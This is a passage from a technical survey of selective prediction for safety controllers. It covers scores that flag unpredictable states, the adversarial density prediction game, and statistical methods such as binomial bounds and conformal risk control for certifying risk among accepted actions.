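On later dates in the collections used for training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error percentiles was 0.71 to 0.90. (A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The correlation fell when the researchers applied the second model to a different collection without retraining. In a few of these tests, a much simpler score, the variability of recent errors, ranked the forecasts slightly better than the model did. Retraining on 30% of the forecast dates in the new collection recovered much of the loss.

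The next table shows the average error on the Tourism collection for one of the two forecasting networks, before and after rejecting about 40% of forecasts. The second model had been adapted to the collection using data from earlier dates. Errors are on a symmetric percentage scale, where lower is better.

| Score used to reject forecasts | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| None (keep all forecasts) | 0.288 | 0.272 |
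| Width of the prediction interval | 0.325 | 0.259 |
| Variability of recent errors | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Second model | 0.215 | 0.180 |
| Actual errors, known in hindsight | 0.172 | 0.144 |

On the monthly data, rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the average error. The researchers had calculated those intervals from recent errors, a common way to express uncertainty. Narrow intervals went with larger errors, as in the invented ensemble C, so this failure can happen with real data.

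An error-predicting model can detect some silent errors, because it can learn from past errors which recognisable kinds of state regularly make the forecaster confident and wrong. It has no data to learn from when a kind of failure has never happened. The version tested here also uses only the recent values of one series, so it would miss an outside influence such as El Niño unless the builder added it as an input.

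The percentiles also don't measure the absolute size of an error, which a safety controller needs to know. If one robot arm usually misses its target by a millimetre and another by 10 centimetres, a forecast at the 20th percentile is good by each arm's own standard, but the second arm may still hit someone. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures relative risk and gives no calibrated guarantee. A controller would need a second model that predicts the error in absolute units or the probability that the error exceeds the safety margin.

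### Likelihood ratios and distances

If a builder has examples of right and wrong predictions, there is a best possible way to rank new cases. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. The score is

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is the probability density of state x among correct predictions and p_w(x) is its density among wrong ones. For any given share of correct predictions rejected, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions.

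The ratio s(x) ranks cases in the same order as the probability of being right, which is the ranking Chow's rule uses when all errors are equally bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prediction is right are s(x) multiplied by the overall odds. If a model is right 60% of the time, its overall odds are 1.5, so a case with s(x) = 3 has odds of 4.5, or an 82% chance of being right.

Nobody knows the two densities exactly, so every practical score is an approximation. For a classifier, the simplest score is the highest class probability, which ranks cases optimally if it is calibrated. Another is the margin between the two highest raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. Rescaling the raw outputs by the same factor can change how cases rank by highest probability, but not by margin.

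Distance scores use the network's internal representation of each case. The usual version measures how far a new case is from the training examples, which helps to detect thin data. But a familiar case can still be noisy. Heng and Soh therefore separate the training examples that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong. In one version, u is the distance from the new case to nearby correct examples and v is the distance to nearby wrong ones, and the score is

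s(x) = log(v/u)

In practice, they average the logarithms of the distances over several neighbours and find that 25 to 50 neighbours work well. Another version treats the correct and wrong examples as bell-shaped clusters and measures the distance to each.

They tested these scores on photographs mixed with sketches, artistic renditions and distorted images. The table shows one image classifier's area under the risk-coverage curve (the selective risk averaged over all coverages) on seven test sets.

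| Score | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Distance to training examples | 9.8% |
| Highest class probability | 8.4% |
| Distance to correct and wrong examples | 5.9% |
| Margin between raw outputs | 5.7% |
| Margin and both distances combined | 5.0% |

Separating the correct and wrong examples greatly improved the distance score, but the margin alone did slightly better and takes almost no computation. Combining the two worked best. The gains were much smaller on a set of product reviews, where the best combination had an average risk of 13.6%, compared with 13.9% for the highest class probability.

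The formula is less reliable for unfamiliar states because the absolute distance cancels out. A case with u = 1 and v = 2 gets the same score as one with u = 50 and v = 100, although the second is far from everything the model has learned. This may not matter often, since Heng and Soh's scores also did best on images of objects absent from the training data. Still, a safety controller should check the absolute distance separately.

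It also needs enough failures to learn from, and a system that rarely causes harm will have few. Heng and Soh tested only classification and suggest time series forecasting as future work. A builder could count a forecast as correct when its error is within a tolerance, but would have to test whether the results hold for forecasting.

### Tests on observed weather

Several of these scores have counterparts in weather research. In *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, Mayer and Barnes (2021) predicted the circulation over part of the North Atlantic from tropical conditions 22 days earlier. They used the network's confidence as the selection score and found that it identified forecasts of opportunity, which are forecasts made from more predictable states.

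They then traced the predictions back to the parts of the tropics that contributed most. The results included areas already known to influence weather at higher latitudes and a possible new pattern. A high confidence score is more credible when the prediction relies on a known physical link. The new pattern could be real or a coincidence, and the confidence score alone isn't enough to tell which.

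Albers and Newman calculated their score with a linear inverse model, a simple statistical model fitted to weekly weather maps from the winters of 1979 to 2015. It estimates how today's pattern will evolve on average and treats the rest as random noise. In the model's standard form, the noise does not depend on the starting state, so the model cannot detect states in which the noise is unusually low.

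The score from this model, which needs little compute, also ranked the forecasts of models that need much more. Over the Pacific, the 10% of forecasts with the highest scores were more accurate than the rest for the statistical model, the European model and a US model, although the difference was smaller for the European and US models. The selection score may therefore not need to come from the model that makes the forecast.

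The score was less reliable over the Atlantic, where it failed at weeks 5 and 6 in the 12 years for which Albers and Newman had forecasts from all three models. With the longer record from 1979 to 2015, it generally identified the statistical model's better forecasts at every range, so 12 years may have been too few. Schloer and colleagues describe the same difficulty for learned models, since a test period long enough to contain several windows of opportunity leaves fewer years for training.

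Even a randomly chosen weather map sometimes resembles the one that occurs, so Albers and Newman also compared the real forecasts with maps drawn at random from past weather. Without such a comparison, a builder could mistake a few lucky forecasts for a period of high predictability.

Forecasters now use this approach. Albers, Newman and colleagues (2023) report in *A Linear Inverse Model for Improved Week 3-4 CPC Operational Outlooks* that the Climate Prediction Center has used a linear inverse model as guidance since late 2020. They also describe a tool that uses the model's expected skill to identify forecasts of opportunity in real time.

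*Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections* (2025) applies network confidence to European winter weather. It defines a forecast of opportunity as a prediction whose certainty is above the 90th percentile, and averages the results over 100 trained networks. The number of such forecasts varied with the type of network, the weather pattern and how many weeks ahead the forecast was.

A percentile threshold like this one sets coverage, but it does not show that any state is predictable. About 10% of forecasts on the data used to set it will pass even if the network's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The builder still has to check that the accepted forecasts are accurate enough to use.

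*Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI* examines climate model simulations and finds that predictability from the tropics varies from decade to decade, even during forecasts of opportunity. A confidence score fitted to one decade may therefore be too high in the next.

### Signals and blind spots

A safety controller can reasonably start with a predicted standard deviation or ensemble spread to detect noise, and a separate distance check to detect unfamiliar states. Once the system has recorded enough errors, the builder can add a model that predicts errors to find states where the main model is often confident but wrong.

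| Score | What a favourable value signals | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | The members agree, so errors probably grow slowly from this state | Errors that all members share; changes in the signal |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | The predictable shift is large compared with the noise | A wrong estimate of the signal; changes in noise, if the model assumes it is constant |
| Predicted standard deviation | Similar training cases had small errors | Unfamiliar states |
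| Abstention learned in training | The network could learn to predict similar cases | Unfamiliar states; a poor choice of α |
| Predicted error percentile | Errors were relatively small after similar recent history | New kinds of failure; outside causes; the absolute size of the error |
| Class probability or margin | One answer is well ahead of the others | Confident mistakes |
| Distance to training examples | The state is familiar | Familiar states that are noisy |
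| Distance to correct and wrong examples | The state is closer to past successes than to past failures | States far from both; too few recorded failures |

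## Choosing when to forecast and over what length of time

Every score in the previous section needs a model of the system, past cases or both. A forecaster needs neither to predict an average, even on a sequence designed to be hard to predict, if the forecaster can choose when the averaging period starts and how long it lasts. Drucker (2011) proved this for a problem called the density prediction game in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*.

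### The density prediction game

An opponent writes down n numbers between 0 and 1, chosen by any method. The forecaster sees them one at a time and must make exactly one forecast, at any point before they run out. To make it, the forecaster picks a length w and predicts the average of the next w numbers. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual average.

The opponent may know the forecaster's strategy but not its random choices, and cannot change the sequence once the game has begun. Drucker's version used only 0s and 1s. Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, allow any numbers in the range and give a shorter proof. For a sequence of n = 2ᵏ numbers, the strategy is:

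1. Pick a whole number j from 1 to k at random.
2. Divide the sequence into blocks of 2ʲ numbers and pick one of the blocks at random.
3. Wait until the first half of that block has passed, and calculate its average.
4. Predict that the second half will have the same average.

For the eight numbers 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 (so k = 3), the strategy can lead to seven different forecasts.

| Block | Forecast (average of first half) | Actual average of second half | Squared error | Chance of picking the block |
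|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| All eight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

The expected squared error is 1/3. This is worse than always forecasting 0.5, which never gives a squared error above 1/4. The strategy only becomes useful on longer sequences.

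### Why averaging over time scales works

The opponent could try to increase the error by reordering the same four 0s and four 1s. The next table shows the average squared error for each block length.

| Sequence | Blocks of 2 | Blocks of 4 | Block of 8 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

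Reordering moves the error from one time scale to another, but the total over the three scales is always 1.

Drucker's proof shows why. Start with the average of the whole sequence, μ, then move to the average of its left or right half at random, then to half of that half, and so on down to a single number. Each step moves the average up or down, with equal chances, by half the difference between the two halves. The steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their mean squares add up to the variance of the sequence. If Dⱼ is the average squared difference between the two halves of a block of length 2ʲ, then

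(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ) / 4 = variance ≤ μ(1 − μ)

The forecaster picks each scale with probability 1/k, so

expected squared error = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ) / k ≤ 4μ(1 − μ)/k ≤ 1/k

A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has limited variance, and the opponent has to spread it over k scales. MacMillan, Hilditch and Ouellette (2025), in *Expected correlation in time-series analysis*, illustrate this with a checkerboard, an image borrowed from the computer scientist Uriel Feige. From far away the board looks evenly grey, and from very close it looks almost all one colour. Neighbouring points differ sharply only at distances in between.

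### How slowly the error falls

Since k = log₂ n, the bound on the expected squared error is of order 1/log n. For about a million numbers (k = 20) it is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the bound requires squaring the length of the sequence. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the forecaster needs k = 100, or about 10³⁰ numbers, which would take roughly 40 trillion years to collect at a billion a second.

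No strategy can do much better against the worst sequences. Qiao and Valiant prove this with a random sequence that varies on every scale. They give the whole sequence the value 1/2 and split it in half repeatedly. At each split, each half gets the value of the piece it came from plus a random change with mean zero and variance 1/(4k). After the last split, the values are all 0s and 1s. Any stretch the forecaster chooses contains an unseen piece that makes up at least a quarter of it. The variance of the stretch's average is therefore at least (1/4)² × 1/(4k) = 1/(64k), and the expected squared error is at least as large.

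This lower bound also applies to forecasters who study the data before choosing when to forecast. The simple strategy chooses without looking at the data, so in the worst case, looking for predictable states can reduce the guaranteed error by at most a factor of 64, however long the sequence is. Selection scores are still worth building because real systems are often much easier to predict than the worst case, as the winter forecasts over the Pacific showed.

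The forecaster must choose both the moment and the length of the forecast. If the opponent knows the moment in advance, they can flip a coin to make all the later numbers 0 or all of them 1. If the opponent knows the length, they can fill the sequence with blocks about half that long, each randomly set to all 0s or all 1s. Qiao and Valiant show that in both cases the expected squared error can stay at 1/64 or more, however long the sequence is. A routine outlook for weeks 3 and 4 has a fixed length, so the 1/log n guarantee does not cover it.

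MacMillan and colleagues extended the bound to continuous signals and tested the strategy on 427 time series, including weather records, transformer temperatures and simulated dynamical systems. The errors were close to the upper bound for all but a few series. This may be because the strategy's error depends on the variance of the series and the number of scales, as the equation above shows, so the strategy gains little from any other regularity in the data.

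They also considered forecasts for a period that starts after a delay, which matter to a controller that needs time to react. If the delay is three times as long as the period, the bound slightly more than doubles.

Their results also show that averaging a series over longer periods tends to make it look more correlated over time, even if the system is no more predictable. Anyone who tests a selection score over many averaging periods should expect some apparent predictability from averaging alone and compare the score's results with that baseline.

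### When forecasts can start only at certain times

Many forecasters cannot start whenever they like. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, give the example of an investor who cannot trade a commodity in some seasons. In their version of the game, the forecaster can start a forecast only at times on a given list, though numbers keep arriving between those times.

The spacing of the start times can matter more than how many there are. Let l₁, l₂, …, lₘ be the gaps from each allowed start to the next, with the last gap running to the end of the sequence. Liu and Qiao define the approximate uniformity U as the largest value, over all runs of consecutive gaps, of

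(total length of the gaps in the run) / (longest gap in the run)

U acts as an effective length for the sequence. It is large only when there are many consecutive gaps and none of them makes up much of their total length.

| Allowed start times | Length of sequence | Number of starts | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every 100 steps | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Gaps that double: 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 1,023 | 10 | 2.0 |
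| One gap fills the middle third, others fill the middle third of each remaining part, and so on | 59,049 | 2,047 | 3 |

Liu and Qiao prove that a forecaster can achieve an expected squared error of order 1/log U. Their method merges neighbouring gaps into at least about U/2 stretches whose lengths differ by no more than a factor of two. It then applies nearly the same strategy as before, using these stretches in place of single numbers.

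They also prove that no strategy can guarantee an error below 1/(16U²). To show this, they fill each gap at random with all 0s or all 1s. Any forecast then covers a period in which a single unseen gap makes up at least 1/(2U) of the total. In the last two rows of the table, U stays at about 2 or 3 even if the sequence continues the same pattern for much longer, so the guaranteed error never approaches zero. With doubling gaps, each new gap is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the forecaster never has enough history to judge it.

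Randomly scattered start times are much less harmful. If each step is independently an allowed start with the same probability, and there are enough starts, U is usually large and the 1/log U guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor. The best achievable error for other schedules is still unknown in general, but Liu and Qiao construct some for which it is of order 1/U, far below 1/log U.

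Forecasting only in windows of opportunity restricts start times in a similar way. A controller that forecasts only during El Niño winters, or after the stratospheric winds break down, has few start times, with long, irregular gaps between them. Unlike real windows, however, the allowed start times in Liu and Qiao's game are fixed before the sequence begins and are no easier to forecast from than any other time.

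If a selection score is unrelated to predictability, forecasting only from high-scoring states removes start times without making the remaining ones any better. With m start times left, no strategy can guarantee an error below order 1/log m, and the guarantee can be much worse if they are badly spaced. The forecaster would do better to ignore the score and choose at random among all the start times.

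### What a safety controller can use

A controller can use these results for quantities whose average matters, such as energy use, machine wear or the number of cases it sends to human reviewers. The average over the next day may be predictable even when the next minute is not, so the builder should test several forecast lengths before deciding that the system should abstain in a given state. The strategy also takes little compute and can serve as a baseline that any learned predictability score should beat on the same data.

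Qiao and Valiant (2021), in *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning*, apply the idea to choosing a model. The learner chooses one moment to pick a model and a period over which to use it. Its excess loss is the model's average loss over that period minus that of the best candidate. Picking the model that did best in the preceding period can fail, even with very long sequences, because tiny differences in past performance can determine the choice. Their algorithms instead pick at random, with higher probabilities for models with lower recent losses. With N candidates and a sequence of length n, the best of these algorithms has an expected excess loss of order (log log N + log log n)/log n. But excess loss only compares the chosen model with the other candidates, so it can be zero even if all of them are dangerous.

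The guarantee on averages is of little use for rare harms. Suppose that 1 marks a harmful step, 0 marks a safe one, and one step in a thousand is harmful. For a sequence of about a million steps, the bound 4μ(1 − μ)/k is 0.0002, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.014, or 14 times the rate of harm. A forecast with an error of that size cannot distinguish a period with no harmful steps from one with many times the usual number.

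Drucker also studied a problem closer to a single dangerous action. A frog wants to cross a road once, can wait as long as it likes, and dies if a car passes during the minute it takes to cross. It sees past traffic but cannot see a car coming. If at most 10% of minutes have a car in the long run, the frog can survive the crossing with a probability as close to 90% as it likes. It adds one chip to a pile after each clear minute and removes nine after each minute with a car. It picks a random minute within an interval, and the taller the pile is at that minute, the more likely the frog is to cross. If it doesn't cross, it starts again with a longer interval.

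If traffic is heavier than the frog assumed, the frog's chance of death still stays at about 10% or less, because it becomes less likely to cross at all. This is useful for a controller with a safe fallback. But no strategy can guarantee more than 90% survival, because cars may arrive independently, in which case past traffic doesn't help predict the next minute. Where 10% of moments are dangerous, timing alone cannot reduce a controller's chance of harm to one in a million. The controller needs information about the current state, which a selection score is supposed to provide.

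All these guarantees also assume that the sequence does not react to the forecaster. This assumption can fail. Other drivers may brake when a car starts to pull out, and an attacker who can see when a controller is about to act can change what happens next. In the density prediction game, an opponent who learns the chosen moment just before it arrives can pick at random whether the rest of the sequence is all 0s or all 1s. The expected squared error is then at least 1/4, however much earlier data the forecaster has.

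## Setting a threshold that limits the risk of accepted cases

A builder needs held-out data to turn a selection score into a rule such as "act only where at most 5% of actions cause harm". This data consists of past cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the predictor or the score. If the score is poor, the limit can still hold, but the controller must abstain more often.

### Searching for a threshold

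In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv give an algorithm for choosing the threshold. Suppose that a fixed threshold accepts n held-out cases, of which k are errors. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so they compute an upper bound b on the true rate by solving

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, the bound is at least as high as the true rate in 95% or more of calibrations. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound.

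It applies to one threshold, fixed in advance. A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may well pick one that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tries with a binary search:

1. Sort the m held-out cases by score and set the threshold at the score of the middle case.
2. Compute the bound, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
3. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
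4. Repeat for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, halving the remaining range each time, and report the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 held-out cases, the search tests 13 thresholds, and each gets one thirteenth of the allowed probability of error. The last threshold may have failed, so the builder still has to compare its risk bound with the limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They set a limit of 1% and δ = 0.001. The resulting rule accepted 79% of a separate set of test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. But the reported bound of 0.99% looks too low. It is based on about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, and for those counts the equation gives about 1.5% with the correction for 13 thresholds and 1.3% without it.

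The correction covers only the 13 thresholds that the search visits, but those thresholds depend on the errors in the data, and the search could have ended at any of thousands. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoid this problem by fixing a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any outcomes and correcting for the whole list. If the builder also compares several scores, every combination of score and threshold counts as a candidate, as in *ShiftGuard*.

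### A worked calibration

Suppose a builder has 1,000 held-out situations, sets a limit of 5% harm among accepted cases and δ = 0.05, and chooses five candidate thresholds in advance. The table uses invented counts and gives two bounds for each threshold, one with δ divided equally among the five candidates (0.01 each) and one with the full 0.05.

| Threshold | Accepted | Harms | Observed rate | Bound, δ divided by five | Bound, full δ |
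|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

Dividing δ by the number of tests is the Bonferroni correction. With this correction, the lowest threshold that passes is 0.7, so the controller acts in half of all situations. A builder who looked only at the observed rates would have chosen 0.6. At 0.9 there were no harms, but the corrected bound is higher than at 0.8 because it is based on only 100 cases.

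*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this kind of calibration. For each candidate threshold, the builder tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit by calculating how likely a result at least this good would be if the risk were exactly at the limit. For the threshold of 0.6, that probability is about 3%, which is below the 5% cutoff for a single test but above the 1% cutoff under the Bonferroni correction.

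They recommend fixed-sequence testing when the builder can guess in advance which thresholds are safest. The builder tests from the strictest threshold to the loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. In the example, this certifies 0.6 and raises coverage from 50% to 70%. But the sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases. If the strictest one accepted only 20, the bound would be 14% even with no errors, and the test would stop there.

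*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* also describes a simpler option for builders with plenty of data, which is to pick one threshold on a development set and then certify only that threshold on fresh data. With either method, the certificate covers the complete system as it was during calibration. If someone later retrains the predictor or changes how it computes the score, the builder has to calibrate again.

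*Learn then Test* also handles several limits at once, which suits a controller that has one threshold for predictability and another for unfamiliar states. A pair of thresholds passes only if it meets every limit. In a test on CIFAR-10, Angelopoulos and colleagues used one threshold to reject unfamiliar images, with a limit of 5% on the share of familiar images wrongly rejected. The other threshold determined which labels the system listed as possible, with a limit of 1% on the share of accepted cases where the list omitted the right label. The system rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection, but the method did not guarantee that rate.

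### How many cases a low limit needs

If none of the n accepted cases caused harm, the equation for the bound b reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For small b, this gives b ≈ ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n with 95% confidence. To certify a limit of 1 harm in 10,000 actions at that confidence, a builder therefore needs about 30,000 accepted cases without harm, and more if any harm occurs. If the system accepts 30% of situations, collecting 30,000 accepted cases takes about 100,000 situations.

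| Harms among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed | Situations needed at 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 158,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 210,000 |

These figures are for a single threshold. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the first row would rise to about 53,000 accepted cases.

The controller's true rate of harm also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the controller has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 accepted cases with no harms. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

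The cases must also be independent, so 30,000 consecutive moments from one car journey would not qualify. A forecaster who issues one forecast a week would need about 1,900 years to collect 100,000 cases. Simulation can supply cases faster, but the certificate then applies only to simulated conditions.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, since a stricter rule accepts fewer of the same held-out cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes this point with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the observed risk is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is again the number of accepted cases. For rare harms, this inequality requires far more accepted cases than the binomial bound does. With ε set to 1 in 10,000, it requires about 184 million, compared with 30,000.

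The binomial bound works only when each outcome is either right or wrong. For losses measured on a scale, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares three alternatives on 716 test settings with language models. At strict risk limits, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 settings, and a bound that also uses the variance of the losses certified 72. A third bound, which treats each case as a bet against the claim that the risk is too high, certified 80.

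Most settings failed with all three, and often no bound could have helped. If the system's risk without abstention is μ and the limit is α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of cases, even if every case it rejects would have been an error. Kotte calculates that a model with a risk of 24% and a limit of 10% has to reject at least 15.6% of its inputs, and one with a risk of 42% at least 35.6%. It takes a few minutes to check this before calibrating anything. For rare harms the minimum is rarely the obstacle. A controller that causes harm in 1% of situations and has a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs to reject only about 1% of them, but only if its score ranks the dangerous ones perfectly.

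### Average risk and selective risk

Some methods instead limit the marginal risk, which is the average loss over all situations, with abstentions counted as zero. It equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage, so a controller that acts in 1% of situations and causes harm in half of those has a marginal risk of 0.5%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) suggests limiting the marginal risk when total harm must stay within a fixed amount, and the selective risk when each accepted case should be low-risk. For the same value, the selective limit is stricter, because any system that meets it also meets the marginal limit. Neither limit counts harm caused by the fallback.

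Marginal risk is easy to control with conformal risk control, whose original rule Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, summarises. For losses between 0 and 1, the builder picks the lowest threshold at which

total loss on the n held-out cases + 1 ≤ α(n + 1)

The 1 is added to account for the worst possible loss on the next case. With a marginal limit of 1% and the 1,000 situations in the worked example, the accepted cases can include at most nine harms. A threshold of 0.8 meets this limit with four harms, but 0.7 exceeds it with ten.

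The rule requires the held-out cases and the next case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence. The guarantee holds only in expectation, averaged over all possible calibrations. If nine calibrations in ten gave zero risk and the tenth gave a 10% risk, the average would still meet a 1% limit. A builder who calibrates once and then deploys thousands of copies should prefer a guarantee that holds with high probability.

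Selective risk is harder to control because it is a ratio, and the threshold affects both the harms in the numerator and the accepted cases in the denominator. Several methods, including *LEC* (2025), therefore count each accepted error as 1 − α and each accepted success as −α, where α is the risk limit. The selective risk is within the limit exactly when the expected total is zero or less.

The original rule also needs a loss that never rises with the threshold, but selective risk can rise, as it did for the ten forecasts in the first section. With α = 20%, their total is −0.6 after the first three, +0.2 after the fourth and −0.2 after the sixth, so the limit is met at 30% coverage, exceeded at 40% and met again at 60%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) handles this by ruling out any threshold looser than one that has failed. On these ten forecasts, it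 would give 30% coverage even though 60% also meets the limit, and its guarantee becomes exact only as the amount of held-out data grows without bound.

Selection also disturbs exchangeability. Suppose the builder sets the threshold at the score of the middle-ranked held-out case. That case's score then equals the threshold exactly, which a new case's score will almost never do. Because the held-out cases helped set the threshold and the new case did not, the accepted held-out cases are no longer interchangeable with the new one.

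### Guarantees for the accepted cases

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, restore exchangeability by including the new case's score when they set the selection threshold, so that it influences the threshold as much as each held-out score does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for cases that pass a selection rule. The drawback of including the new score is that the system has to recompute the threshold for each new case. Xu and colleagues also offer a version with thresholds that the builder computes once and reuses, which has a high-probability guarantee but needs independent cases.

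Both versions control the errors of prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. On CIFAR-10, with a 10% limit and a target coverage of 70%, the reusable version had a risk of about 9.6% and listed about 2.5 labels per accepted image. A controller might act only when every outcome in the set is safe, but that would be a second round of selection. If the sets miss the true outcome in 10% of accepted cases and the controller acts in half of all accepted cases, up to 20% of its actions could cause harm.

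Angelopoulos keeps the single answer and the uneven loss, and relies instead on stability, meaning that the risk changes little when the builder adds or removes one held-out case. If the threshold barely moves after such a change, the average loss exceeds the limit by at most a small amount β. When the score ranks cases well, the running error rate crosses the limit once and β is small. But one case can shift the threshold a lot if the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of scores.

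With 1,000 held-out photographs and a 90% accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy among accepted cases was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. *Learn then Test* was far more conservative on the same task. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the held-out data, but has no proof that this works in general. Because β measures an average over all cases, the error rate among accepted cases can exceed the limit by as much as β divided by the coverage. The paper's final bound leaves out this division, which matters most for a system that rarely acts. A β of 0.006 is tolerable when the error limit is 10%, but it is 60 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

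Bai and Jin calculate an e-value for each new case, which is a non-negative number E such that the average of E × loss is at most 1. A large E is therefore evidence that the loss is small. If the system accepts a case only when E ≥ 1/α, the loss in every accepted case is at most α × E × loss, so the marginal risk is at most α. The losses can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the cost of pursuing a drug candidate that turns out not to work. If the builder also gives each case a benefit, then with plenty of data the best score ranks cases by expected loss divided by expected benefit, instead of by risk alone.

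The selective version works on a batch of m new cases. It accepts the r cases with the highest e-values, where r is the largest number for which all r of those values are at least m/(αr). This limits the expected average loss per accepted case in the batch, which suits a laboratory choosing compounds from a library. The selective guarantee adds nothing for a controller that decides one state at a time, because the average loss per accepted case in a batch of one equals the marginal loss.

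A system can meet any of these risk limits by almost never acting. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies a maximum selective risk, a minimum coverage and a minimum average benefit, which together hold with probability 1 − δ. The benefit includes a fixed penalty for each abstention. The builder trains the system on one dataset, fixes the candidate thresholds on a second and uses a third only once, for certification. If no candidate passes, the algorithm reports that the limits are infeasible. This is useful for a safety controller because the builder then knows not to deploy it.

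With 35 candidates, 30% coverage and δ = 0.05, their formula would need about 840,000 situations with no harms to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, while the binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction would need about 220,000. The fixed penalty for abstaining is also a poor fit for a car that might stop either at the roadside or in a junction.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Risk it limits | Main assumptions |
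|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound or *Learn then Test* | High probability | Selective | Independent cases; candidates fixed in advance |
| Original conformal risk control | In expectation | Marginal | Exchangeable cases; a loss that never rises with the threshold |
| Xu and colleagues, threshold recomputed for each case | In expectation | Selective, for prediction sets | Exchangeable cases; a loss that never rises as the set grows |
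| Xu and colleagues, reusable thresholds | High probability | Selective, for prediction sets | Independent cases; candidates fixed in advance |
| Angelopoulos | In expectation | Selective | Exchangeable cases; a stable threshold |
| Bai and Jin, single case | In expectation | Marginal | Exchangeable cases |
| Bai and Jin, batch | In expectation | Selective, averaged over the batch | Exchangeable cases |
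| Yu and Liu | High probability | Selective, with minimum coverage and benefit | Independent cases; three datasets; a minimum sample size |

For a controller that acts on one state at a time, the binomial bound with thresholds fixed in advance is the best starting point. With high probability, it limits the risk among accepted cases, and for rare harms it needs less data than the joint certificate. Guarantees in expectation need only somewhat less data. Even the original rule for marginal risk needs at least 9,999 held-out cases to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000.

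### Individual states and changed conditions

All these limits apply to averages, so none of them limits the risk in a particular state. If a car's controller meets a limit of 1 harm in 10,000 actions but takes 1% of its actions at roundabouts and causes harm only there, its rate of harm at roundabouts could be 1 in 100. The builder can calibrate roundabouts separately, but would need 30,000 accepted cases there, or about 3 million accepted cases in total. The builder can't divide the data finely enough to give each state its own limit, because the exact same state almost never comes up twice.

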